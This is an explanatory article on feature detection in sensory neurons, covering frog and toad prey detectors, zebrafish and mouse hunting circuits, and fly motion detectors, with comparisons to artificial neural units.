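# Feature detection in the nervous system and its relation to artificial neural networks

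## Receptive fields, tuning and the artificial neuron

Feature detection is the process by which the nervous system picks out particular patterns, such as an edge, a small moving object or a face, from everything that reaches the sense organs. Individual neurons do much of this detection. For example, a neuron in a cat's visual cortex may fire rapidly when a bar of light at one angle appears in one small part of the scene, and hardly at all when other things appear there. Physiologists established the basic facts between the 1920s and the 1960s by recording from single cells, mostly in horseshoe crabs, frogs, cats and monkeys. In the same decades, mathematicians and engineers designed simplified neurons that led to the units in today's artificial neural networks. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts worked in both fields, publishing a mathematical neuron in 1943 and later co-writing the best-known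 study of feature detection in the frog.

### Spikes and firing rate

A neuron receives signals on its branching dendrites and sends its own signal down a long fibre, the axon. That signal consists of spikes, electrical pulses that each last about a thousandth of a second. In the 1920s the Cambridge physiologist Edgar Adrian developed ways of recording from single nerve fibres and found that the spikes in a fibre are always the same size. A stronger stimulus produces more frequent spikes and activates more fibres, as the Nobel Prize website's page *Edgar Adrian* explains. Pietzsch, in *Speed read*, describes the spike as an all-or-nothing response, in which a fibre fires a full spike if its input reaches a threshold and otherwise does not fire. The firing rate, the number of spikes per second, therefore reflects the strength of the stimulus.

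Firing rate is not simply proportional to stimulus strength, however. In 1931 the American physiologist Keffer Hartline and his colleague C. H. Graham split the optic nerve of a horseshoe crab until only one active fibre remained, then shone light on the receptor that fed it. A very wide range of light intensities produced only a modest range of steady firing rates. The fibre also fired fastest just after the light came on and then settled to a lower rate, a decline called adaptation. Hartline (1967) concluded in *Visual receptors and retinal interaction* that receptors respond most strongly to certain features of the stimulus, especially change, before any other neuron is involved.

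### Receptive fields and tuning curves

Hartline next recorded from fibres on the surface of the frog's retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. These fibres are the axons of ganglion cells, the retina's output neurons. Each cell responded only to light within an area of about a square millimetre of retina, which Hartline called its receptive field. The fields overlapped heavily, but cells with overlapping fields could respond differently. Some fired while a light was on, others only after it dimmed, and a third group fired briefly both when the light came on and when it dimmed. Physiologists call these on, off and on-off cells. Very slight dimming can trigger an off cell. In Husbands's *An Interview with Horace Barlow*, Barlow, a physiologist, recalls that the shadow of a visitor's cigar smoke on a frog retina produced a long and vigorous off discharge.

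The concept extends to other senses. A neuron that responds to touch has a receptive field on the skin (Mollon, 1977, *Neural Analysis*).

A tuning curve shows which stimulus a neuron responds to best within its receptive field, the region where a stimulus must fall to affect the neuron's firing. To obtain one, an experimenter varies a single property of the stimulus, such as the angle of a bar, and plots the neuron's average firing rate against it. The peak marks the preferred value, and the width shows how selective the neuron is. Around 1950, Barlow made a related measurement in the frog, plotting the sensitivity of ganglion cells against the size of a spot of light. Sensitivity fell as the spot grew beyond a certain size.

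Even when a neuron's tuning curve is known, its firing rate alone is not enough to identify the stimulus, which limits claims about what the neuron signals. For example, a rate of 40 spikes per second might come from a faint bar at the preferred angle or from a bright bar at a slightly different one.

### Centre and surround

Barlow's larger spots lost their effect because they also covered a region that inhibited the cell. Stephen Kuffler found the same kind of opposition in the cat and published in the same year as Barlow. In *Discharge Patterns and Functional Organization of Mammalian Retina* (1953), he explored the receptive fields of single ganglion cells with a spot of light 0.2 millimetres across. In one cell, a spot at the centre of the field produced spikes while the light was on. The same spot half a millimetre away produced spikes only after the light went off, and a spot in between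 produced both responses. Other cells had the reverse layout, with an off centre and an on surround.

Kuffler then flashed two spots together, one in the centre and one in the surround, and found that their effects opposed each other, which is called centre-surround antagonism. Two strong spots each reduced the response to the other, and a much stronger spot could suppress the response to the weaker one altogether.

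A small calculation on a three-by-three square of points shows its effect. The middle point has a weight of +8, and each of its eight neighbours has a weight of −1. The calculation multiplies the light at each point by that point's weight and adds up the results.

| Light on the patch | Weighted sum |
|---|---|
| 10 units everywhere | 80 − 80 = 0 |
| 20 units everywhere | 160 − 160 = 0 |
| 10 units on the middle point only | 80 |
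| 10 units on the eight neighbours only | −80 |
| An edge: 10 units on the middle and right columns | 80 − 50 = 30 |
| The same edge one step over: 10 units on the right column only | −30 |

Uniform light of any brightness gives a result of zero, a central spot gives a large result, and an edge gives a result whose sign depends on which side of the edge the middle point is on. An array of such cells would respond along the borders of objects but not across their evenly lit interiors.

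The standard continuous version replaces the nine weights with two bell-shaped curves, a narrow positive one and a broad negative one. *Learning parallel and hierarchical mechanisms for edge detection* gives it in this form:

S(x) = k_c exp(−x² / 2r_c²) − k_s exp(−x² / 2r_s²)

Here x is the distance from the middle of the field, k_c and k_s set the strengths of centre and surround, and r_c and r_s set their widths. Over a two-dimensional patch, the centre and surround responses to uniform light cancel exactly when k_c r_c² = k_s r_s², so a surround three times as wide as the centre needs only a ninth of the centre's peak strength. The formula fits the ganglion cells called X cells well, but it fails for Y cells, which do not simply add up the light across their fields.

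Exact cancellation is an idealisation even where the formula fits. Many of Kuffler's cells still fired for a second or two when diffuse light came on. *The mysterious middlemen making your vision pop*, a review of retinal circuits, attributes the antagonism mainly to horizontal and amacrine cells, which carry signals sideways across the retina. Hartline had measured a simpler case in the horseshoe crab, where two neighbouring receptors fired 53 and 46 spikes in a second and a half when lit separately, but only 43 and 35 when lit together.

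### From the camera to the feature detector

A frog's retina has about a million receptors and half a million ganglion cells, and each ganglion cell receives signals from many thousands of receptors. This wiring makes more sense if each ganglion cell measures something about the pattern of light across its whole receptive field than if the eye sends the brain a point-by-point copy of the image, which the wiring would blur badly. In 1959 Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues used this anatomy in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* as part of their argument against the older view that the eye sends such a copy.

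Their procedure amounts to a definition of a feature detector. They first looked for the stimulus that made a fibre fire most, then for the aspect of that stimulus that mattered, such that changing everything else made little difference. A feature detector must therefore be selective for a pattern and invariant to properties that are irrelevant to it. Both are necessary, because a cell that fires at any light detects nothing in particular, and a cell that fires only for one exact image, at one brightness and in one position, would almost never fire.

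Barlow (1969), in *Pattern Recognition and the Responses of Sensory Neurons*, called the two operations logically quite different and suspected that they need different wiring. His example was a cell in the rabbit's retina that responds to movement in one direction. The cell kept its preferred direction when the background light changed and when the moving spot was darker than the background instead of brighter. Its firing rate did vary, and Barlow proposed that a graded response might signal how certain it is that the feature is present.

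By this standard, the centre-surround cell is a limited feature detector. It is selective for local contrast and fairly insensitive to overall brightness, but its response changes when the pattern moves or its light and dark areas are swapped.

The idea that cells might detect things useful to the animal came from the study of behaviour. Konrad Lorenz and Nikolaas Tinbergen had shown that simple stimuli can set off complete instinctive actions. Herring gull chicks, for example, peck at a long rod with a red spot near the end much as they peck at a parent's bill. Tinbergen called such a trigger a sign stimulus. Barlow told Husbands that this work, which suggested that fairly primitive discriminations happen early in the sensory pathways, was one of two inspirations for his frog experiments. The frog's on-off cells responded best to small moving objects, and their receptive fields were about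 the size of a fly at striking distance, so in 1953 he suggested that they act as fly detectors.

Eight years later, Barlow (1961) generalised the idea in *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*. He compared sign stimuli to passwords, which early stages of the nervous system might separate from all other input. This separation need not determine what the animal does. For example, a cell could separate touches worth scratching from other touches, and a later stage with more information could determine whether the animal scratches.

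In 1953, the only evidence for fly detectors was a match between what excited the cells and what frogs eat, and Barlow later said that he could see no practical way to take it further. He could have compared frogs with toads, which hunt slower prey, but he judged that the work would be very hard. The name "fly detector" is also a problem because, as Mollon reports, researchers later found similar cells in the retinas of many vertebrates, including primates. A preference for small moving objects therefore does not by itself show that a cell exists for catching flies. Lettvin and colleagues strengthened the case by testing a much wider range of objects and sorting the frog's fibres into four channels, each responding to its own kind of pattern.

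### The artificial unit

McCulloch and Pitts based their model neuron on logic. In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943), they reduced the neuron to a device whose inputs and output are each 0 or 1. The unit fires if the number of active excitatory inputs reaches a threshold and no inhibitory input is active. With two excitatory inputs, it computes AND if the threshold is two and OR if the threshold is one. Networks of these units can carry out any finite logical operation on their inputs, but the designer has to choose the connections.

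The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt removed that restriction in 1958 with the perceptron, a network whose connection strengths change with experience. Both devices fit one formula, which most artificial networks still use:

y = f(w·x + b)

The inputs form a list of numbers x, and w is a list of weights, one for each input. The expression w·x is the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its weight. The bias b raises or lowers this total, and the function f turns the result into the output y. For McCulloch and Pitts, f is a step from 0 to 1, b is minus the threshold, and an inhibitory input has a negative weight large enough to outweigh all the others. Many modern networks use a function that replaces negative totals with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

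In the nine-point patch, the weights are w and the light is x. Sinauer's textbook demonstration *Ganglion Receptive Fields* uses a resting rate of 10 spikes per second. If the cell has the same rate, b is 10. The function f replaces negative values with zero, since no cell can fire fewer than zero spikes. Uniform light then gives 10 spikes per second, the central spot gives 90 and the edge gives 40. Lighting only the neighbours gives −70, which f turns into zero.

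Neuroscientists call this the linear-nonlinear model of a sensory neuron, because a weighted sum (the linear step) comes before f (the nonlinear one). To estimate w from recordings, they commonly show random flicker and average the images that came just before each spike. Plotting the measured firing rate against w·x then gives f. The mathematics is the same as in an artificial unit, but each weight in a network belongs to one connection, while w in the model of a ganglion cell describes the combined effect of all the cells between the light and the recording electrode.

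If f never decreases, no choice of weights lets a single unit respond strongly to both a bright spot and a dark one. Let x describe a pattern by how far each point is above or below the average brightness. If the pattern raises the unit's output above the resting level, w·x is positive. The pattern's photographic negative is −x, so its weighted sum is negative and it cannot raise the output above rest. Barlow's rabbit cells responded to both bright and dark spots. A network can do so with two units, one for each polarity, that feed a third. This is a basic reason why artificial networks and models of the visual system have several layers.

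### What the formula leaves out

The output y is a single number, usually read as a firing rate, so it leaves out the timing of spikes, which can carry information. When Kuffler raised the intensity of a spot of light in three tenfold steps, the delay before the first spike fell from 93 milliseconds to 36, then 22, then 15. In principle, a downstream cell could use this delay to judge brightness before it had received enough spikes to estimate a rate.

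The formula also treats the neuron as a single unit that adds up its inputs, but real dendrites can amplify or block signals locally before they reach the cell body. In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London trained artificial networks to imitate a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron, and needed five to eight layers.

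Feedback is missing as well. The inhibition that Hartline measured runs in both directions, so the output of each receptor depends on the outputs of its neighbours, which depend on it in turn. His equation for receptor p is

r_p = e_p − Σ K_pj (r_j − r⁰_pj)

where e_p is the rate the receptor would have alone, r_j is the actual rate of neighbour j, K_pj is the strength of the inhibition, and a neighbour counts only once its rate exceeds the threshold r⁰_pj. This is a weighted sum with thresholds, much like the artificial unit, but the unknown rates stand on both sides, and all the equations have to be solved together. Signals also travel back from later stages of the brain to earlier ones, and Barlow suggested in 1961 that they might change which pattern an early cell passes on.

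Finally, the formula keeps w fixed, but real receptive fields adapt. *Adaptation-Dependent Synchronous Activity Contributes to Receptive Field Size Change* reports that the receptive fields of 70 frog ganglion cells that respond to dimming shrank by about 22 per cent on average as the cells adapted to a flickering checkerboard. *Dopamine-Mediated Circadian and Light/Dark-Adaptive Modulation of Chemical and Electrical Synapses* reports that in the cat the surround weakens in darkness and almost vanishes after about half an hour. Weights fitted in bright light may therefore describe the same cell poorly at night.

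### From the retina to the temporal lobe

In primates, most ganglion cells send their axons to the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay in the middle of the brain, which passes the signals to V1, the first visual area of the cortex. V1 contains the simple and complex cells, which respond to edges and bars at particular angles. The pathway for object recognition then runs through V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). Many neurons in V4 respond best to curves, textures or colours, and some in IT respond mainly to faces. Along the pathway, receptive fields grow larger and responses depend less on exact position. Artificial networks for vision have a similar series of layers, and convolutional networks apply the same weights at every position in the image. Frogs have no such series of cortical areas, and much of their pattern detection happens in the eye.

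## How frogs and toads detect prey

A frog hunts by sight and responds to little except movement. It will starve surrounded by food that isn't moving, but it leaps at almost any small object that moves like an insect, including a dangled piece of meat. These habits made the frog a good subject for Lettvin and colleagues, who wanted to know which patterns its eye detects. Their study, which McCulloch and Pitts co-wrote sixteen years after introducing their artificial neuron, showed that single fibres in the optic nerve can be highly selective. Later experiments on toads traced a circuit beyond the eye that separates prey from other moving objects.

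### Four channels in the frog's optic nerve

The team laid a frog on a cork board and placed an aluminium hemisphere, about 36 centimetres across, around one eye. Magnets held small objects against the inside of the hemisphere, and an experimenter moved them with a larger magnet on the outside. A fine metal electrode recorded spikes from single fibres in the optic nerve. The team measured the objects in degrees of visual angle, the angle an object takes up at the eye. One degree was about 3 millimetres on the hemisphere.

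Nearly all the fibres fell into four groups.

| Channel | Width of receptive field | What excites the fibre | What has little or no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sustained contrast | About 2° | A sharp edge, lighter or darker than the background, that enters the field and may then stop | Switching the general lighting on or off |
| Net convexity | Larger, 7° in one example | A small dark object with a curved or pointed edge | A straight edge, or a pattern that moves as a whole |
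| Moving edge | About 12° | Any visible edge while it moves | A stationary edge |
| Net dimming | About 15° | A fall in brightness, including one caused by a large dark object | A rise in brightness, which stops the firing |

The fibres' responses depended very little on the general level of light. When the team dimmed the lamp by a factor of about 300, they could barely see the objects, but the fibres responded much as before.

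Lettvin and colleagues considered the convexity detectors the most remarkable of the four. A fibre did not respond when a dark square slightly wider than its receptive field moved in with a straight edge in front, but it responded well when the same square moved in with a corner in front. The best stimulus was a dark object about half as wide as the field. If the object stopped inside the field, the fibre kept firing for a long time, but a tenth of a second of darkness ended the discharge permanently.

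In another test, the team waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass, taken from a frog's point of view, in front of the eye. A convexity detector did not respond. They then used a magnet to hold a fly-sized object, one degree across, on the picture. The fibre responded strongly when only the object moved, but not when the object and the picture moved together. It was therefore selective for a small object that moved relative to its surroundings. Centre-surround antagonism alone does not explain this, because a simple centre-surround cell also responds to straight edges. The team suggested that ganglion cells combine several simpler operations performed by the cells that send them input, but they had not yet worked out how.

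The evidence for the four groups is mostly descriptive. The paper contains sample recordings rather than tuning curves, because the authors thought moving patterns vary in too many ways to measure one by one. They also found some fibres with properties between those of the contrast and convexity groups.

The fibres run to the optic tectum, the main visual centre of the frog's brain, where each group ends in its own layer. Each layer forms a map of the retina, and the four maps line up. A tectal cell with dendrites in all four layers could therefore combine four kinds of information about the same place in the scene. The signals arrive at different times because dimming fibres conduct at about 10 metres per second and the thin contrast and convexity fibres at 0.2 to 0.5 metres per second. Over one centimetre, a signal takes about 1 millisecond in a dimming fibre and 20 to 50 milliseconds in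 the thin fibres.

### Worms and anti-worms

To find out which visual signals an animal uses to recognise prey, an experimenter has to measure its behaviour as well as the activity of its neurons. The German neurobiologist Jörg-Peter Ewert began doing this with common toads in the early 1960s. A toad that notices prey first turns towards it, then approaches, looks at it with both eyes and snaps. It rarely turns towards an object that does not look like prey, so the number of turns per minute measures how prey-like the object is.

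Ewert, Borchers and v. Wietersheim (1978), in *Question of Prey Feature Detectors in the Toad's Bufo bufo (L.) Visual System*, used this measure with 20 toads. They began with a black square, 2.5 millimetres on each side, moving past a white background 7 centimetres from the eye. They then lengthened it in steps, up to ten times, either along its direction of movement or across it. Within limits, lengthening the object along its path made it more effective as prey, while lengthening it across its path made the toads turn less and less. Toads therefore treat a long bar as prey when it moves along its own axis, as a worm does. They largely ignore the same bar when it moves broadside on, which Ewert's laboratory called the anti-worm. Only the direction of movement can explain the difference, since the two stimuli have the same size, shape and darkness.

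The team expressed the preference as a single number:

D = (R_W − R_A) / (R_W + R_A)

Here R_W is the response to the worm and R_A the response to the anti-worm. D is +1 if only the worm evokes a response, 0 if both evoke the same response and −1 if only the anti-worm evokes one. The formula works for both turns per minute and spikes per second, so researchers can use it to compare a toad's turning directly with the firing of its neurons.

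Toads treat a horizontal bar as a worm when it moves sideways and as an anti-worm when it moves up or down. Their preference for worms holds at different speeds and distances, but it is weaker for some contrasts. Ewert reports in *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads* that toads distinguish worms from anti-worms less sharply when the bars are white on a black background. They also snap at the front end of a black worm but at the back end of a white one, so they usually miss the white one. In both cases, the toad aims at the end where light is changing to dark.

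### A circuit that compares length with width

The toad's retina has three main classes of ganglion cell relevant to prey detection, R2, R3 and R4, with receptive fields roughly 5, 9 and 14 degrees wide. R3 and R4 correspond to the frog's moving-edge and dimming fibres. Ganglion cells send signals to both the tectum and the pretectal thalamus, which lies just in front of the tectum.

In Ewert's model, T5.1 cells in the tectum respond more strongly the further a moving object extends along its direction of movement, while TH3 cells in the pretectal thalamus respond more strongly the further it extends across that direction. T5.1 cells excite a third type, the T5.2 cells of the tectum, and TH3 cells inhibit them. A T5.2 cell therefore fires most for an object that is long in the direction of movement and narrow across it.

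All these cells have approximately round receptive fields, so the shape of the field cannot distinguish length from width. Ewert attributes the distinction to how the two stimuli unfold in space and time. At the 7.6 degrees per second used in the recordings, a bar of 16 by 2 degrees moving lengthwise takes about 2.1 seconds to pass a given point, and its front edge is 2 degrees wide. Moving broadside on, it passes in about a quarter of a second, and its front edge is 16 degrees wide. Lasting stimulation along a narrow track indicates a worm, and a brief change along a wide front indicates an anti-worm. Both the duration and the width of the front depend on the bar's orientation relative to its movement, so one T5.2 cell can make the distinction for movement in any direction.

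This example uses invented numbers to show how the comparison works. Suppose an object extends a degrees along its path and c degrees across it. Let T5.1 fire at 10 + a spikes per second and TH3 at 2c. T5.2 fires at the T5.1 rate minus the TH3 rate, or not at all if the result is negative.

| Object | a | c | T5.1 | TH3 | T5.2 | T5.2 without TH3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small square | 2 | 2 | 12 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
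| Worm | 16 | 2 | 26 | 4 | 22 | 26 |
| Anti-worm | 2 | 16 | 12 | 32 | 0 | 12 |
| Large square | 16 | 16 | 26 | 32 | 0 | 26 |

This T5.2 cell is an artificial unit with two inputs, weighted +1 and −1. If the toad turns whenever the cell fires more than 7 spikes per second, it turns towards only the worm and the small square. Removing the inhibition makes it turn towards all four objects and lowers the cell's D from 1 to 0.37.

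Recordings from toad neurons fit this scheme. Ewert and colleagues compared the toads' turning with the firing of 10 to 21 cells of each type. When they lengthened the bar along its path, the correlation was 0.9 for every cell type. When they lengthened it across its path, the correlation was still 0.9 for T5.2 but only 0.5 for T5.1 and 0.2 for TH3, as one would expect if neither T5.1 nor TH3 is enough alone. This test is coarse, because each curve had only five bar lengths and the team recorded the neurons in paralysed toads, not in the animals whose turns it counted.

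### Evidence that the circuit controls behaviour

The activity of T5.2 cells could correlate with prey-catching even if the cells had no part in it, so Ewert's group recorded from them in freely moving toads. When a worm entered a cell's receptive field at the side of the toad's view, the firing rate rose steeply, and the toad began to turn just after the rate peaked. When the worm moved in front of the toad, the cell fired briskly before the snap and stopped during it. An anti-worm produced only one or two spikes, and the toad stayed still. When a toad was inattentive, even the worm produced only weak firing and no turn.

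Researchers used electrical stimulation to test whether activity in these regions is enough to produce the behaviour. Current from an electrode near prey-selective cells in the tectum made toads turn or snap with no prey present. The movement matched the location in the visual field that the stimulated part of the tectal map represents. Stimulating the pretectal thalamus produced avoidance or escape instead.

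Researchers used lesions to test whether the inhibition is necessary. In one experiment, they recorded from a T5.2 cell and then used a second electrode to destroy part of the pretectal thalamus on the same side. The cell then fired strongly in response to the anti-worm, and the toad turned towards it. Toads with such lesions treated every moving object as prey and no longer tried to escape from large ones.

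The lesion result is the strongest evidence for the model, because removing one input changed the neuron and the behaviour in the same way. However, it does not isolate the TH3 cells, because a lesion destroys every cell type in the area. Electrical stimulation also excites many kinds of cell. The inhibition seems to do more than subtract, since T5.2 still prefers the worm after the loss of TH3 in the worked example, while Ewert found that the discrimination disappeared. One reason may be that pretectal inhibition normally stops excitation from spreading through the tectum. Some of it may also weaken the signals that retinal fibres deliver there. Neuropeptide Y, a signalling molecule that pretectal cells produce, has this effect. *Neurochemical Coding of a Behavioral Circuit Breaker* treats the chemistry as unsettled, with neuropeptide Y and the common inhibitory transmitter GABA both as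 candidates. It also reports that toads shown a worm and an anti-worm together do not move towards the prey.

One T5.2 cell is probably not enough to trigger a snap. Its receptive field is about 25 degrees wide, too wide to locate a worm precisely, but several cells with overlapping fields could locate it together. Other brain regions determine whether the toad acts on these cells' signals. The striatum, a forebrain region, normally reduces the pretectal inhibition, and toads with damage to part of it ignore prey.

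### Prey recognition without experience

Toads do not have to learn to tell a worm from an anti-worm. Their tadpoles eat plants, and Ewert reports that young toads prefer the worm after metamorphosis even if they have never caught prey. The preference sharpens as they mature.

Experiments on nerve regrowth suggest how an animal could inherit such a circuit. Lettvin and colleagues cut the optic nerve in a few frogs and examined them about three months later. The fibres had grown back to roughly their original places on the tectal map, and all four groups had returned to their correct layers. Chance or practice is unlikely to produce such order, so the fibres probably follow chemical or other cues to their targets. However, this result covers only the wiring from eye to tectum, not the connections between TH3 and T5.2 cells.

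Experience can still change what a toad accepts as prey. Toads that are repeatedly fed by hand lose much of their selectivity and begin to respond to large moving objects. If researchers then inactivate a forebrain area related to the mammalian hippocampus, the original preference returns, so the learning evidently adjusts the inherited circuit without replacing it.

### The dispute over "bug detectors"

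Lettvin and colleagues wrote that they were tempted to call the convexity detectors "bug perceivers", and "bug detector" became the usual name. The photograph experiment best supports the name, since the fibre responded to the fly-sized object and not to the scenery. But the frogs lay still throughout, so the team could not connect a fibre's firing with a leap or a snap.

The toad experiments suggest that a retinal cell does less than the name implies. In the 1978 comparison, R2 cells reached a correlation of 0.8 as the bar grew longer across its direction of movement, so the retina contributes to prey detection, but the other two retinal classes reached only 0.5 and 0.3. In freely moving toads, retinal ganglion cells also respond to an object's visual angle, while tectal cells respond to its actual size, as the toad's prey-catching does. A nearby beetle and a distant bird can take up the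 same visual angle, so a cell that measures only the angle cannot tell them apart.

The physiologists Grüsser and Grüsser-Cornehls also rejected the idea that any class of retinal cell detects prey, but they disagreed with Ewert about the tectum. They found no tectal cells suited to the task and proposed that a frog does not recognise what it sees until it has reacted. Ewert replied that they had misreported his data, and that the first turn is already selective, so recognition must come before it. The choice of species may explain part of the disagreement. Ewert found that the worm preference was strongest in common toads and weakest in water frogs, and he credits his discovery partly to working with toads. The toad results therefore cannot show exactly what a frog's convexity detectors contribute, and Lettvin and colleagues had limited their interpretation to the frog.

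Even T5.2 cells respond to moving objects other than worms, though less strongly, so they are not strictly worm detectors. Ewert prefers the term "prey detector" and interprets the firing rate as a measure of how likely an object is to be prey.

### Comparable cells in zebrafish and mice

Zebrafish larvae begin to hunt single-celled paramecia at five days old. In *A dedicated visual pathway for prey detection in larval zebrafish* (2014), Semmelhack, Donovan and colleagues held larvae in a gel with their tails free and showed them moving dots. A program trained on 369 labelled videos distinguished hunting movements from ordinary swimming. Dots 3 degrees wide triggered the most hunting, and dots 10 degrees wide triggered far less.

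The researchers then imaged the ends of retinal fibres in eight of the areas they reach. The fibres in one area, AF7, responded most to dots of 2 to 3 degrees and also responded to live paramecia. The other seven areas did not respond to the small dot. When the team destroyed the fibres in AF7 with a laser, the larvae spent only 40 per cent as much time hunting as before, while similar damage to a neighbouring area had no such effect. These fibres are the closest known match to the frog's supposed bug detectors, with the advantage that an experiment connects them to hunting. The remaining hunting could depend on fibres that the laser missed or on other retinal cells.

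AF7 lies in the pretectum, which in fish larvae promotes hunting instead of suppressing it as in toads. In *Pretectal neurons control hunting behaviour*, researchers made larvae hunt by activating the tectum with light. This worked much less often after they had destroyed a group of pretectal neurons. Semmelhack and colleagues suggest that fish may differ from toads because of the kind of prey they hunt. A fish looking for a small dot can rely largely on size, which the retina can measure, while a toad has to compare an object's length with its width.

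More recent recordings complicate the idea of a dedicated prey channel. In *The visuomotor transformations underlying target-directed behavior*, Zhao, Tong and colleagues (2025) imaged 188,272 cells in seven zebrafish larvae. Many tectal neurons that responded to a small prey-like dot also responded to a disk 15 degrees wide that made the larvae freeze. They suggest that these cells may signal where an object is more than what it is. Tectal cells also respond to larger objects in well-fed larvae than in hungry ones, according to *The tectal melanocortin system modulates energy-dependent visual avoidance behavior in zebrafish*. As in toads, the ability to detect prey is partly innate. In *Experience, circuit dynamics, and forebrain recruitment in larval zebrafish prey capture*, larvae that had never met prey still responded to it, though less often than experienced larvae.

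In mice, the evidence for retinal prey detectors is weaker. *Neurocircuitry of Predatory Hunting*, a review, describes one class of mouse ganglion cell, W3, as a type of bug detector because it responds best to small moving targets, but finds too little evidence that mice use it for hunting. In *Task-specific regional circuit adaptations in distinct mouse retinal ganglion cells*, Oesterle, Ran and colleagues (2025) studied another class, the sustained ON alpha cells. Large stimuli strongly suppress these cells in the part of the retina that sees the area in front of the mouse. The team fed reconstructed scenes of cricket hunts into models of the cells and trained a small artificial network to judge from the output whether a cricket was present. The network was more accurate when the models included this strong suppression than when they did not, especially when the cricket was within about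 20 centimetres.

The model shows that the cells' signals could help a mouse find a cricket, but not that mice depend on them. Oesterle and colleagues say that no single ganglion cell type supports hunting. They also cite work by Krizan and colleagues showing that mice hunt using a class of neurons in the superior colliculus, the mammalian counterpart of the tectum. The best evidence for specialised hunting cells in mice, as in toads, therefore comes from beyond the retina.

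## How neurons detect motion and locate sound

A single photoreceptor gives the same signal whether a bar crosses its receptive field from the left or from the right, so it cannot produce the direction preference that Barlow found in the rabbit's retina. A circuit can detect direction only by comparing signals from different places at different times. Borst, Haag and Mauss (2019), in *How fly neurons compute the direction of visual motion*, list three requirements for such a circuit: inputs from at least two points, different timing on the two inputs, and a nonlinear combination of the results. Simply adding the signals would not distinguish the directions, because their total over time is the same for both. Researchers understand this comparison best in the fruit fly *Drosophila*, where they have traced it to particular cells and synapses. Owls and mammals locate sounds in a similar way,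 by comparing the timing of signals from their two ears.

### Delay and compare

In 1956, the biologist Bernhard Hassenstein and the physicist Werner Reichardt measured how a beetle on a spherical maze turned in response to moving patterns. To explain the turns, they proposed that the beetle's visual system contains hundreds of copies of a small detector:

R(t) = A(t − τ)B(t) − A(t)B(t − τ)

A and B are the signals from two neighbouring points, and τ is a delay. The first product is large when something passes the first point and reaches the second about τ later. The second product is large for motion in the opposite direction, and the detector subtracts it from the first.

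Suppose A lies 5 degrees to the left of B, τ is 100 milliseconds, and a bright edge moves at 50 degrees per second. The edge then takes 100 milliseconds to travel between them. Let each input signal 1 as the edge passes and 0 at other times.

| Movement | Time | A(t) | B(t) | A(t − τ)B(t) | A(t)B(t − τ) | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rightward | 0 ms | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rightward | 100 ms | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
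| Leftward | 0 ms | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leftward | 100 ms | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

If the whole scene brightens at once, A and B are equal, the two products cancel and R is zero.

The detector does not measure speed directly, because its output peaks at one speed and falls on either side of it, as Borst and Groschner (2023) explain in *How Flies See Motion*. If each signal lasts 60 milliseconds, the delayed signal from A overlaps the signal from B for the full 60 milliseconds at 50 degrees per second. The overlap falls to 35 milliseconds at 40 degrees per second and to 10 milliseconds at 100. The output also depends on contrast, since doubling both signals quadruples R.

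The formula also predicts an illusion that psychologists call reverse-phi. If a moving pattern switches from light to dark on its way from A to B, A is +1 and B is −1, so rightward movement gives R = −1. Humans, macaques and flies all respond to such patterns as if the patterns were moving the other way. Flies turn in the wrong direction, according to *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* (Garcia-Duran, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues, 2026).

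In 1965, Barlow and William Levick proposed a different scheme for the rabbit's retina, in which delayed inhibition blocks the response to motion in one direction. A rightward detector passes on the signal from A unless a delayed signal from B arrives at the same moment. When the edge moves right, it reaches A first, and the inhibition from B comes too late to block A's signal. When the edge moves left, it reaches B first, and 100 milliseconds later the delayed inhibition cancels the signal from A.

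| Stimulus | Hassenstein-Reichardt | Barlow-Levick |
|---|---|---|
| Edge moving right | +1 | 1 |
| Edge moving left | −1 | 0 |
| Flash at A only | 0 | 1 |
| Flash at A and B together | 0 | 1 |

The flashes distinguish the two schemes because a Hassenstein-Reichardt detector needs activity at both points, while a Barlow-Levick detector responds to one point unless inhibition stops it. An experimenter can also flash two neighbouring points in turn and compare the response to the second flash with the response to that flash alone. A larger response when the flashes follow the preferred direction indicates enhancement, and a smaller response when they follow the opposite direction indicates suppression.

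### T4 and T5 cells

A fruit fly's eye has about 750 facets, and neighboring facets point about 5 degrees apart. Behind them, the optic lobe repeats the same set of cells in columns, one for each facet. The signal splits into two pathways about two synapses from the photoreceptors. The ON pathway carries increases in brightness to the T4 cells, which respond to moving bright edges, and the OFF pathway carries decreases to the T5 cells, which respond to moving dark edges.

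Each column has four kinds of T4 cell and four kinds of T5 cell, which prefer movement forwards, backwards, upwards or downwards. The cells for each direction send their axons to a separate layer of the lobula plate, a later stage of the optic lobe. According to *Visual processing in the fly, from photoreceptors to behavior*, the exact directions vary across the visual field to match the pattern of image motion that the fly's own movement produces.

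None of the main input cells to T4 and T5 prefers a direction, so T4 and T5 are the first cells in the pathway that do. When researchers used genetic methods to block both types, large motion-sensitive cells further along stopped responding to movement, and walking flies stopped turning with a moving pattern. Blocking only T4 removed the responses to bright edges, and blocking only T5 removed the responses to dark ones. Blocking one cell type at a time gives more specific evidence than the lesions in toads.

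A T4 or T5 cell receives different inputs along its dendrite, which spans several columns.

| Part of the dendrite | Main inputs to T4 | Main inputs to T5 |
|---|---|---|
| Side that preferred movement reaches first | Mi9: slow, inhibitory | Tm9: slow, excitatory |
| Centre | Mi1 and Tm3: fast, excitatory | Tm1, Tm2 and Tm4: fast, excitatory |
| Side that preferred movement reaches last | Mi4, C3 and CT1: inhibitory | CT1: inhibitory |

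With three groups of inputs, a cell could use both schemes at once. To test this, Jürgen Haag and colleagues used a telescope to flash light onto single neighbouring columns and measured calcium inside the cells, which rises with their activity. A flash on the side that preferred movement reaches first enhanced the response to the next flash in the preferred direction, while a flash on the other side suppressed the response to the next flash in the opposite direction. *Complementary mechanisms create direction selectivity in the fly* gives a reason for combining the two schemes. Each product in the Hassenstein-Reichardt formula is only weakly selective, so the output is a small difference between two large signals, which noise can easily disturb. Suppressing responses to the opposite direction before the subtraction makes that difference larger.

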